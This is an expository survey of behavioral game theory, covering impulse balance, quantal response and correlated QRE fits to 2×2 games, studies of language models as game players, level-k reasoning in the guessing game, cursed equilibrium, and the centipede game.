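Let p be the probability of up and q the probability of left. Up earns player 1 one point more than down against left and 10 points less against right. With a sample of seven, player 1 goes up only if all seven opponents went left, because the 10 points lost against a single right exceed the six gained against six lefts. So p = q⁷. Left earns player 2 one point more than right against down and 10 points less against up, so player 2 goes left only if all seven opponents went down, and q = (1 − p)⁷. The solution is p = 0.057 and q = 0.664.

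For impulse balance, player 1 can guarantee 9 by going down. To make losses count double, Selten and Chmura halve everything above the guaranteed payoff, so 10 becomes 9.5. A player 1 who goes up against right gets 0 and regrets missing 9.5. One who goes down against left gets 9 and regrets missing half a point. These impulses balance when

9.5 p(1 − q) = 0.5 (1 − p)q.

Player 2 can guarantee 8, so 18 becomes 13 and 9 becomes 8.5. Player 2's impulses balance when

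5pq = 0.5 (1 − p)(1 − q).

The solution is p = 0.068 and q = 0.580. The 2008 paper printed 0.088 for p, which does not satisfy the equations.

| Theory | Up | Left | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.048 |
| Logit QRE, λ = 8.84 | 0.070 | 0.882 | 0.037 |
| Logit QRE, λ = 1 | 0.043 | 0.628 | 0.005 |
| Action sampling, seven observations | 0.057 | 0.664 | 0.001 |
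| Payoff sampling, one try of each action | 0.379 | 0.504 | 0.125 |
| Payoff sampling, six tries of each action | 0.071 | 0.645 | 0.002 |
| Impulse balance | 0.068 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| *Observed average* | 0.079 | 0.690 | |

Nash equilibrium is nearly right about player 1, but its prediction for player 2 is far too high. Trying each action once is the worst rule here. A player who tries up will probably face an opponent who plays left, and so earn 10. The player then has an even chance of comparing this 10 with a 9 from the other action, which makes up look better.

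### A ranking and its correction

Selten and Chmura ranked the theories, from best to worst, as impulse balance, payoff sampling with six tries, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant. They concluded that the three newer theories clearly outperformed the two established ones.

The original study's calculations contained errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2009), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'*, reanalyzed the data and found that Nash equilibrium fits worst and the other four theories fit about equally well. The *American Economic Review*, which had printed the original study, published their correction in 2011.

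The estimate of λ was probably one of the mistakes. The 2008 paper gave 8.84 as the best fit, a value at which QRE is almost the same as Nash equilibrium. Brunner and colleagues estimated λ once for these games and three times from earlier matching pennies experiments, and none of the four estimates was above 3.62. As the table shows, a lower λ brings QRE much closer to the data in game 1.

In their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games* (2011), Selten, Chmura and Goerg accepted the corrections and ran a different significance test. All four alternatives still beat Nash equilibrium in both types of game. Impulse balance did better than the two sampling theories in the games that are not constant-sum and worse in the constant-sum games, so the three were level overall. Both sampling theories did significantly better than QRE over all twelve games, and no comparison favored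 QRE. They therefore rejected the conclusion that the four are indistinguishable. The safest reading is that Nash equilibrium performs worst, the sampling theories have a small lead over QRE on these data, and the large gap the 2008 paper reported between the new theories and QRE has disappeared.

The two sides also disagreed about why impulse balance works. Brunner and colleagues applied the theories to earlier experiments and added the double weight on losses to every theory. The other three alternatives to Nash equilibrium then did better than impulse balance. Selten and colleagues answered that the same change makes Nash equilibrium and both sampling theories fit the twelve games worse, so the weight on losses can't fully explain why impulse balance works.

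Their other argument was that impulse balance has no parameter to adjust, so it can make predictions before an experiment is run. Brunner and colleagues saw the weight of 2 as a parameter that Selten had fixed, and thought this made the theory less suited to fitting data. But the other theories' parameters were unstable across Brunner and colleagues' four estimates. The best sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling, and the best λ ranged from 0 to 3.62.

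Predicting play in new games is the natural way to settle this. *Generalized Impulse Balance* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2013) extended impulse balance to three actions per player and tested it on 26 new games, in all of which it came closer to the data than Nash equilibrium. That is good evidence, though Nash equilibrium was again the weak competitor. Impulses also seem to describe how people adjust in Selten's horse. Neugebauer and colleagues found that impulses explained the pattern of play there much better than perfect equilibrium did, although the point where the impulses balance is itself a perfect equilibrium.

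### Predicting a region instead of a point

Each of the five theories predicts one exact pair of probabilities, so real play will always differ from the prediction at least slightly. In 2021 Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium, which has no parameters and predicts sets of choices and beliefs. It assumes that players choose an action more often the higher they expect its payoff to be, as in regular QRE. Their beliefs about their opponents' choices can be wrong, but must rank their own actions by expected payoff in the same order as the opponents' actual choices would.

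In game 1, down is better for player 1 when the probability of left is below 10/11, and left is better for player 2 when the probability of up is below 1/11. Two sets of choices are consistent with each player choosing the better option more than half of the time. In one, player 1 goes up less than 1/11 of the time and player 2 goes left between half and 10/11 of the time. In the other, player 1 goes up between 1/11 and half of the time and player 2 goes left less than half of the time. In either set, player 1 might believe that the probability of left is 20% or 80%, since down is better under both beliefs.

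The Nash equilibrium is a corner of the first set. Logit QRE starts in the second set and crosses into the first as λ rises past about 0.5. The observed average, 8% up and 69% left, is in the first set.

By the same reasoning, eight of the twelve averages fall inside the predicted sets, and the other four are at most seven percentage points outside. Each set covers between 8% and 24% of all possible pairs of probabilities, so chance would produce far fewer than eight hits. In game 7, one of the misses, player 1 played up 14% of the time, so player 2 earned about half a point more from right than from left, yet chose left more often. If the players care only about their own points, no regular QRE allows this, whatever the noise.

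Goeree and Louis ran experiments in which subjects reported their beliefs as well as making choices. Some of their games have one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies but several M equilibria. Players had trouble coordinating in these games, which existing theories did not predict. M equilibrium predicted choices and beliefs well compared with leading behavioral models. But it does not predict where in a set play will end up, so economists may not be able to use it to work out how much behavior will change when a payoff rises.

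### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Adding parameters can also make a theory more flexible. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) does this by loosening correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In Aumann's setup, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by disobeying.

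Zhao and colleagues let players obey a recommendation even when disobeying would gain them a little more. For each action the mediator might recommend, a number called a slack limits the product of the expected gain from disobeying and the probability of that recommendation. Many distributions usually satisfy these limits, and the theory predicts the unique one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. If every slack is zero, the prediction for each of the twelve games is the Nash equilibrium. If the slacks are large enough, all four outcomes are equally likely.

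On Selten and Chmura's human data, the mean error was 0.0040 for correlated QRE, 0.0093 for logit QRE and 0.0847 for Nash equilibrium. Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as a theory gives less probability to outcomes that happened often. Correlated QRE had a smaller error than logit QRE in nine of the twelve games, but the difference was statistically clear in only five, four favoring correlated QRE and one favoring logit QRE.

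Zhao and colleagues fitted the theories to the data, so the number of parameters matters. They gave logit QRE one λ per game and correlated QRE four slacks per game, one for each action of each player. Each game has four outcome frequencies, which must add up to 1, so only three are free. Correlated QRE therefore has more parameters than there are free frequencies, but it still can't fit everything because the entropy rule restricts which distributions it can reach. In game 3, its error was 0.0261, against 0.0002 for logit QRE.

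A simpler version with a single slack per game allows a fairer comparison. Its mean error was 0.0072, still below logit QRE's 0.0093, but it did better in six games, worse in five and equally well in one.

Neither theory was tested on a game that had not been used to fit it. The paired games make such a test easy. The slacks limit the gains from switching strategies, and these gains are identical in games 1 and 7, so slacks fitted to game 1 give the same prediction for both games. Subjects behaved differently in the two games, so correlated QRE can fit both well only if its slacks change, and it has no rule for how they should change. The same is true of logit QRE and its λ.

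It is also unclear what the correlation represents. The students chose simultaneously against anonymous partners, with no mediator and no shared signal. If their choices look correlated in the pooled data, it is probably because the data combine groups and periods in which students played differently.

### Language models as players

Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions on the twelve games from six OpenAI language models. The paper's introduction calls them GPT-5.x models, but they range from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, and all six were more than a year old by then. Each request showed the payoff table, asked for a single letter and mentioned no earlier rounds.

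| Players | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two language models | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| One human, one language model | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Correlated QRE had a slightly smaller error than logit QRE when two language models played. To represent a human facing a model, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the human frequencies by the model frequencies, without having any human play against a model. Logit QRE did better on these constructed data, but multiplying the frequencies makes the two players' choices independent, which favors logit QRE because it assumes independence.

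The larger difference is between rows, with logit QRE's error about 26 times as large for pairs of language models as for pairs of humans. The design may be part of the reason, since the students had 200 rounds to adjust, while each language model decision was a first attempt. People also play differently on their first attempt than they do later, which is why theories of inexperienced players make different assumptions about beliefs.

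In seven larger games, with three to seven actions per player, correlated QRE did better in 111 of 147 comparisons and logit QRE in 24. The number of parameters is less of a concern here, because with seven actions each there are 14 slacks and 48 free probabilities. Sixteen of logit QRE's wins came in a single game. It also won in a three-action game when GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played themselves or each other, because they chose the only pure Nash equilibrium 98 to 99% of the time. A high λ can reproduce that, while correlated QRE's entropy rule tends to spread probability over other outcomes. But concentrated play doesn't always favor logit QRE. In four of the other games, correlated QRE won all 12 comparisons involving only these two language models.

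### What λ measures in a language model

Researchers sometimes fit λ to a language model's choices and treat it as a measure of rationality. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their own earlier study of this kind, which covered 1,855 games among seven models, against the raw transcripts. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return blank answers, and the software had silently replaced the blanks with fixed actions. This invalidated the results for one model, Kimi K2, and contaminated measurements in all four types of game.

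In the bluffing game, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Challenging a bluff transfers 4 points from the bluffer to the challenger, while challenging an honest claim transfers 2 points from the challenger to the honest player. Challenging breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, so players holding 3 or less bluff two thirds of the time. The first version of the study gave this rate as 0.34 because it was calculated for a game with different payoffs from the one the models played.

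The λ estimates still use those old payoffs. They also assume that every model initially puts the chance of a challenge at 40% and revises it by a fixed formula. λ therefore measures how closely a model's choices follow the researchers' formula, which may not match how the model evaluates the game.

Even with the right payoffs, λ would depend on their units, as it does for people. For language models it also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising the temperature makes the same model's choices noisier and lowers its λ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore don't compare their estimates with human ones.

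Unlike the correlated QRE study, they also tested predictions on choices they had kept out of the fitting. Each model's usual rate of bluffing alone predicted these choices at least as well as every equilibrium and every version of QRE they tried. The rates ranged from 11% to 73% across models, and a model's rate could depend on the wording of the game. A reworded prompt left Claude Haiku's rate at about 59% but raised GPT-4o mini's from 8% to at least 65%.

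## The guessing game and the company purchase: mistaken beliefs about others

People playing a game for the first time haven't seen how others play it, so their expectations can be badly wrong. In the guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Alain Ledoux used a version in his French magazine in 1981 to break a tie among about 4,000 readers. Economists often call the game a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would choose.

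The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Suppose the highest number anyone might choose is k. The average can't be more than k, so the target can't be more than 2k/3. If k is above 0, the target is below k, and whoever chooses k has a better chance of winning with a smaller number. So in equilibrium k must be 0.

Players could reach 0 by elimination. Since the target can never exceed 66.7, they have no reason to choose a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on toward 0. But getting to 0 takes infinitely many rounds of reasoning, and Dekel and Fudenberg's result suggests that only the first round is safe when players have slight doubts about one another.

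Suppose instead that players take a few steps of reasoning and stop. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 picks 22.2, and a third step gives 14.8. These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own number on the average. In a group of 16, the exact best choice when the others average 50 is 32.6.

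### First guesses and later ones

For *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 subjects in four groups play this game for a prize of about $13 a round. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and no more than 10% reflected three or more steps of reasoning. The best guess would have been about 25, so a player who guessed the equilibrium, 0, would have lost.

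When Nagel changed the target to half the average, the mean guess fell to 27. When the target was four thirds of the average, the median guess was 66, almost exactly one step up from 50. No number is dominated in that version, so eliminating dominated numbers from the top of the range can't explain the guesses, but a few steps of reasoning from 50 can. A Danish newspaper ran the two-thirds game in 2005 with 19,196 participants. The average guess was about 33, with a large cluster at 33.3 and a smaller one at 22.2.

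Guesses fell quickly with repetition. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each round. The group medians were between 28 and 35 in the first round and between 3 and 10 in the fourth, though only one player in the four groups ever guessed below 1.

Nagel found little sign that the players were learning to reason more deeply. If we count steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps was the most common choice in every later round, though the share taking three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth. Nagel preferred a simpler account, in which players whose guess had been too high a fraction of the previous average chose a lower fraction next time, and those whose fraction had been too low chose a higher one. About 73% of the changes fitted this pattern, which resembles the regret behind impulse balance and requires no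 theory of what other people are thinking.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Level-k theory turns these steps into a general model. The modeller first describes a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others and often chooses at random. A player at any higher level k chooses a best response to the belief that everyone else is at level k − 1. These players choose the best action given their mistaken beliefs, whereas players in quantal response equilibrium have correct beliefs but choose noisily.

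Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant in 2004, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players realise that others differ. Let f(j) be the true share of players at level j. A level-k player thinks that the share at each lower level j is

f(j) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)),

and that nobody is at level k or above. Players therefore know the relative sizes of the groups below them but never imagine that anyone thinks as hard as they do. Camerer and colleagues assumed that the levels follow a Poisson distribution,

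f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Each level is τ/k times as common as the one below it, so high levels are rare. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), a paper on simulating people with AI, Camerer and colleagues found that τ = 1.5 often predicts well.

With that value, the two models give these guesses in the two-thirds game:

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
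|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so the player expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. Level-k guesses go to 0 as k rises, but cognitive hierarchy guesses never go below about 22.3, because even the highest-level players know that most people reason only a few steps ahead. The model predicts an average guess of 33.5, a little below the 36.7 that Nagel observed.

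### Telling the types apart

A single guess is weak evidence about how someone reasons. A person who picks 22 may have taken two steps from 50, or may have a good sense of what people usually guess. Better evidence comes from what players look at. In a 2001 experiment, Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta hid the payoffs on a computer screen and recorded which ones subjects uncovered. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, and so needs only their own payoffs. Anyone who predicts the opponent's choice from the opponent's incentives has to look at the opponent's payoffs too. Subjects who didn't search as equilibrium reasoning requires were more likely to make non-equilibrium choices.

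Costa-Gomes and Crawford separated the types more sharply in 2006. Their 88 subjects each played 16 two-person guessing games, in which the two players had different multipliers and permitted ranges. Each type's predicted guesses formed a distinctive list that a subject was unlikely to match by accident, yet 43 subjects matched one type's guesses exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were level 1, 12 were level 2, three were level 3 and eight played the equilibrium. This is the best evidence that some people follow the rules in the model, though about half of the subjects did not fit any type so closely.

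The choice of level 0 is a weak point because every higher level depends on it. In the guessing game, 50 seems natural only because it is the middle of the range. When experimenters let subjects choose any number, including negative ones, first guesses lost this anchor. Modellers also change level 0 from game to game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models, assumes that level-0 players maximise a basic payoff in one game and are too cautious to bid in an auction. Such choices may be sensible, but a modeller who makes them after seeing the data can explain almost anything. In 2014 Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden tested whether one account of level 0 could carry over between three kinds of game with the same option labels, and found that it could not.

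A person's level doesn't carry over well from one game to another either. In 2015 Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber estimated the levels of the same subjects in two families of games and found no correlation between a subject's levels in the two. Knowing which of two subjects reasoned more deeply in the first family did not help to predict which would do so in the second. So level-k may describe how a population divides up in a particular game, but a person's level is not a stable trait.

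### Predicting first attempts at new games

These objections matter less if the aim is to predict what a crowd will do. The right test is then to fit each theory to some games and see how well it predicts people's first choices in others. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown did this in 2017 with ten data sets from earlier experiments. The best existing model combined level-k reasoning with noisy choice, but its fitted parameters did not make sense as descriptions of reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore built a simpler version, which predicted better.

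In 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang trained an algorithm to predict players' first choices and examined the games in which it was right and the economic theories were wrong. These games led them to add risk aversion to the level-1 model, which improved its predictions.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected far more data. They had 4,673 people make 93,460 choices in 1,208 two-by-two games. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback until the end. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues scored each theory on games they hadn't used to fit it. A score of 0% means the theory predicted choices no better than assuming everyone tosses a coin, and 100% means it did as well as a neural network trained directly on the payoffs.

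| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 3 with noisy choice | 75% |
| Level 2 with noisy choice | 76.5% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noisy choice | 77.5% |
| Level 1 with noisy choice and risk aversion | 82% |
| QRE with risk aversion and misjudged noise | 86% |
| Level 2 with risk aversion and misjudged noise | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with noise that varies by game | 96% |

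The score for Nash equilibrium is generous because Zhu and colleagues based it only on how much of the variation between games the theory explained. The squared error of Nash equilibrium was almost twice that of the coin toss, because the theory often predicts that everyone will choose the same action when many people don't.

The level-1 model does surprisingly well for a theory that ignores the opponent's payoffs. On their first attempt, people seem to choose much as they would if the other player were tossing a coin. QRE, which assumes that players have correct beliefs about one another, does no better. Both kinds of model improve when players can misjudge how noisy their opponents are, and models with two steps of reasoning then score the same as equilibrium models. But two-by-two games are a poor test of deep reasoning, because players at different levels often choose the same one of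 the two actions, whereas in the guessing game each level chooses a different number.

The largest gain came from letting noise vary with the game. Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate how precisely people choose in each game, then looked for features that explained the differences. Choices were noisier when the payoffs were unequal or varied a lot, and when finding the equilibrium took more steps. They were more precise when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. The findings held up in 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. In those games, Nash equilibrium explained 26% of the variation, the two models that had reached 86% explained 80 to 81%, and the neural network explained 92%.

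Level-0 behaviour, which is hard to describe, can also be learned from data with a neural network. *ElementaryNet* (2025) uses a network that provably cannot represent strategic reasoning, so any reasoning about the opponent must come from the higher levels.

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses a still larger pool of players, with 119,147 choices by 78,657 people, mostly students, in ten game roles. Nobody played the same role twice, so every choice is a first attempt. But only 1,734 of the players took part in at least five games, and only their choices are much use for testing whether a person's way of playing carries over from one game to another.

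### Buying a company

In the guessing game, players misjudge how others will act. Players can also predict others' actions correctly but fail to see what those actions reveal. Suppose you want to buy a company. The owner knows what it is worth to them, but you know only that this value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The company is worth 1.5 times that value to you. You make one offer, which the owner accepts or rejects. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman tested a problem of this kind in 1985.

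The average value to the owner is 50, so the company is worth 75 to you on average, and an offer of 60 looks attractive. But the owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. Among those companies, the average value is 30 to the owner and 45 to you, so you lose 15. In general, if the owner accepts an offer of b, the company is worth 0.75b to you on average. The chance of acceptance is b/100, so your expected profit is

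(b/100)(0.75b − b) = −b²/400.

Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is 0, even though the company is always worth more to you than to its owner.

A buyer who knows that the owner accepts an offer of b with probability b/100, but ignores what acceptance reveals about the company's value, calculates an expected profit of (b/100)(75 − b). This is highest at b = 37.5, where the buyer expects to gain about 14 but on average loses about 3.5. A level-1 buyer who imagines that the owner sets a random minimum price between 0 and 100 would make the same offer for the same reason.

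Economists call this mistake the winner's curse, a term that comes from auctions. In an auction for something that is worth the same to everyone, the winner is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated its value. E. C. Capen and colleagues noticed this in bids for oil leases in 1971. Thaler (1988) describes auctions of jars worth $8 each. The average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

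### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, built a theory of this mistake. Each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A parameter χ, between 0 and 1, measures the mistake. Suppose a player with private information t takes action a with probability σ(a | t), and σ̄(a) is the average of that probability over everything the player might know. A cursed opponent responds as if the probability were

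χ σ̄(a) + (1 − χ) σ(a | t).

In a cursed equilibrium, every player chooses a best response to beliefs of this kind. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium for games with private information when χ is 0, and players completely ignore the link between others' information and their actions when χ is 1. In the company purchase, the buyer offers 150χ/(1 + 3χ), so a buyer with χ = 0.5 offers 30 and loses 2.25 on average.

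Eyster and Rabin found that values of χ above zero fit a wide range of experiments better than zero does. The theory includes the ordinary equilibrium as the special case χ = 0, so it could never have fitted worse. The consistency of the result across so many different experiments is more informative than the better fit itself.

The theory fits the company purchase itself poorly. Most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects offered between 50 and 75, but no value of χ can produce an offer above 37.5. These buyers seem to have reasoned that an average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to them, and picked a price in between. Even when Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll had 69 students repeat the problem 20 times with feedback, only five learned to offer close to zero.

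In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), Gary Charness and Dan Levin turned the purchase into a problem for one person, replacing the owner with a fixed rule so that subjects had no opponent to misjudge. Subjects still overpaid. Charness and Levin concluded that people are bad at working out what would be true if some future event happened, such as their offer being accepted. If so, the mistaken beliefs about other people that cursed equilibrium and level-k rely on are only part of the explanation.

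### Events that players see and events they imagine

People may do better once the event has happened. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, illustrate the difference with a trading game from Eyster and Rabin's paper. There are three equally likely states, and trade happens only if both players accept. Player 1 learns only whether the state is 3, and player 2 learns only whether it is 1. If they don't trade, both get 0.

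| State | Player 1's payoff from trading | Player 2's payoff from trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |

Player 1 should accept unless the state is 3. Suppose player 2 knows only that the state is 2 or 3. A careful player 2 sees that trade can happen only in state 2, where player 2 would lose a point, and declines. A fully cursed player 2 thinks player 1 is equally likely to accept in either state, expects to gain half a point, and accepts. With cursedness χ, the expected gain is χ − ½, so player 2 accepts if χ is above one half. In laboratory games like this one, subjects trade often.

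If player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the acceptance, player 2 can infer that the state is 2 without having to reason about a hypothetical acceptance. Cursed equilibrium still predicts trade, because it treats a game as a table of complete plans, and the table is the same in both versions. Eyster and Rabin themselves thought this prediction implausible.

In Cohen and Li's alternative, sequential cursed equilibrium, players draw correct conclusions from moves they have seen but neglect what unseen moves would reveal. It predicts trade when the players choose at the same time and no trade when player 2 sees player 1's move first. For moves that nobody makes in equilibrium, Cohen and Li determine beliefs as Kreps and Wilson did, using trembles whose probabilities shrink to zero.

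A voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa supports this distinction. To vote correctly, subjects had to realise that a single vote matters only when the other votes are split, and work out what a split would reveal. Cohen and Li report that 22% of subjects voted strategically when they had to do this in advance, rising to 50% after 40 rounds of detailed feedback. Among subjects who voted after seeing the other votes, the figure was 76% without any feedback. But when subjects who had spent 90 rounds voting after the others had to vote at the same time as them, the share fell by about 54 percentage points. Seeing the votes had not taught them to reason about a split in advance.

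*Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extended the theory in a different direction, to players who are slow to learn even from what they see. After each move, a player's new belief is χ times the old belief plus 1 − χ times the belief that a perfect reasoner would form from the old belief and the move. Suppose a listener with χ = 0.8 thinks there is a 50% chance that conditions are good, and an announcer who always tells the truth says that they are. The listener becomes 60% sure after one announcement and 68% sure after a second, although the second contains no new information. In the trading game, this version predicts the same behaviour whether or not player 2 sees player 1's move, but the voting evidence counts against that prediction.

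The two theories also disagree about bluffing. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, model a crisis between two countries. Country 1 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. It can do nothing, which gives both countries 0, or make a threat. If country 2 concedes, country 1 gets 1 and country 2 loses 1. If country 2 escalates, a strong country 1 attacks, gaining 2 while country 2 loses 2. A weak country 1 would lose 2 in a war, so it backs down, losing 1 while country 2 gains 1.

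In the ordinary sequential equilibrium, a weak country bluffs half the time. Under cursed sequential equilibrium with χ = 1, country 2 learns nothing from the threat and thinks an attack is only 50% likely, so it always escalates. Weak countries therefore never bluff, and country 2 escalates only against strong ones, losing 2 each time instead of the 1 it would have lost by conceding. Under a fully cursed sequential cursed equilibrium, country 2 correctly concludes that a country making threats is probably strong, but it does not connect strength with the decision to attack. Weak countries then bluff about 19% of the time. These three predicted bluffing rates are far enough apart for an experiment to distinguish them.

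## The centipede game: anticipating later mistakes

In a game with several moves, players have to allow for mistakes that nobody has made yet. Rosenthal's 1981 paper on the chain store also introduced the centipede game, in which these future mistakes can matter more than anything the players have already done. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money or pass. Taking it ends the game and leaves the other player the smaller pile. Passing usually makes both piles bigger and gives the other player the same choice. The name comes from a version with 100 moves that Ken Binmore described in 1987.

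*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first laboratory version of the game. In the four-move game, the larger pile is always four times the smaller one, and both double with each pass. Payoffs are in cents.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs to players 1, 2 if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 40, 10 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 20, 80 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 160, 40 |
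| 4 | Player 2 | 80, 320 |
| (nobody takes) | | 640, 160 |

At the last move, player 2 takes because taking pays 320 cents and passing pays 160. Player 1 therefore does better to take at the third move, and by backward induction player 1 takes at the first. The players get 40 and 10 cents, but would have got 640 and 160 if both had passed at every move. Player 1 takes at the first move in every Nash equilibrium, so refinements of Nash equilibrium predict the same outcome.

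But this reasoning requires each player to be very sure that the other will take at the next turn. In units of the smaller pile, taking now earns 4. Passing earns 2 if the other player takes next, and 16 if the other player passes too. If p is the chance that the other player passes, passing is better when 2(1 − p) + 16p is more than 4, or when p is above one seventh. So a player should take only if they are at least 86% sure that the other player would take next.

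### What the students did

Students at Caltech and Pasadena City College played ten games each, with a new opponent every time. Of the players who reached each move, 7% took at the first, 38% at the second, 64% at the third and 75% at the fourth. In a six-move version, the payoffs kept doubling, up to a final payoff of $25.60 for player 1. The rates at its six moves were 0.7%, 6.5%, 21%, 53%, 73% and 85%.

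*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that only one of the 138 subjects took at every opportunity, while nine always passed. One player left with $75 after less than an hour, whereas a first mover who followed game theory would have earned about $7.

Most passes earned players more on average than taking would have. In the four-move game, a player who passed at the third move received 80 cents three times in four and 640 cents otherwise, an average of 220 cents, compared with 160 for taking. Passing also paid more at the first two moves, so players who took early gave up money on average. The quarter of last movers who passed gave up 160 cents each.

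Games ended sooner as subjects gained experience. A 2015 replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

### Working back from a noisy last move

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) extended their model of noisy choice to game trees in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*. In an agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE), every decision is a quantal response to expected payoffs that account for noise in all later decisions. The word "agent" refers to Selten's agent normal form, so players also allow for noise in their own later choices.

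When players can see all earlier moves, we can compute an AQRE by starting at the end. Goeree and colleagues do this for the centipede game with a version of Luce's rule. If taking pays T and passing pays P on average, the chance of taking is

T^λ / (T^λ + P^λ).

With λ = 1, this is Luce's original rule. Goeree and colleagues found that λ = 1.16 fits the two games best.

At the last move, taking pays twice as much as passing, so the chance of taking is 2^1.16/(2^1.16 + 1), or 0.69. Player 1 therefore expects 0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 640, or about 253 cents, from passing at the third move. This is more than the 160 cents from taking, so player 1 takes only 37% of the time. The same calculation gives the chances of taking at the first two moves.

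| Move | Taking pays | Passing pays on average | Chance of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 160 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 160 | 253 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 80 | 185 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 40 | 164 | 0.16 |

One unreliable decision at the last move is enough to make passing the better choice at every earlier move. As λ rises from zero, the chance of taking at the last move rises steadily from one half, while the chances of taking at earlier moves first fall and later rise towards 1.

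McKelvey and Palfrey used the logit rule instead. The logit figures below come from their 2015 erratum, which corrected the estimates for the model with altruists.

| Chance of taking at move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four moves, observed** | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.75 | | |
| Luce | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 | | |
| Logit | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.94 | | |
| Logit with 4% altruists | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.94 | | |
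| **Six moves, observed** | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Luce | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Logit | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Logit with 3% altruists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The Luce version reproduces the steady rise with a single λ for both games, but not the effect of larger stakes. The last four moves of the six-move game are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four, and since Luce's rule depends only on ratios, it gives both the same rates. The students took more often at each of those moves than at the matching move of the four-move game. Logit responds to stakes, but too strongly, so fitting the data takes a λ of 1.70 per dollar in the four-move game and only 0.61 in the six-move game. Even then, it predicts that last movers take more often than they did.

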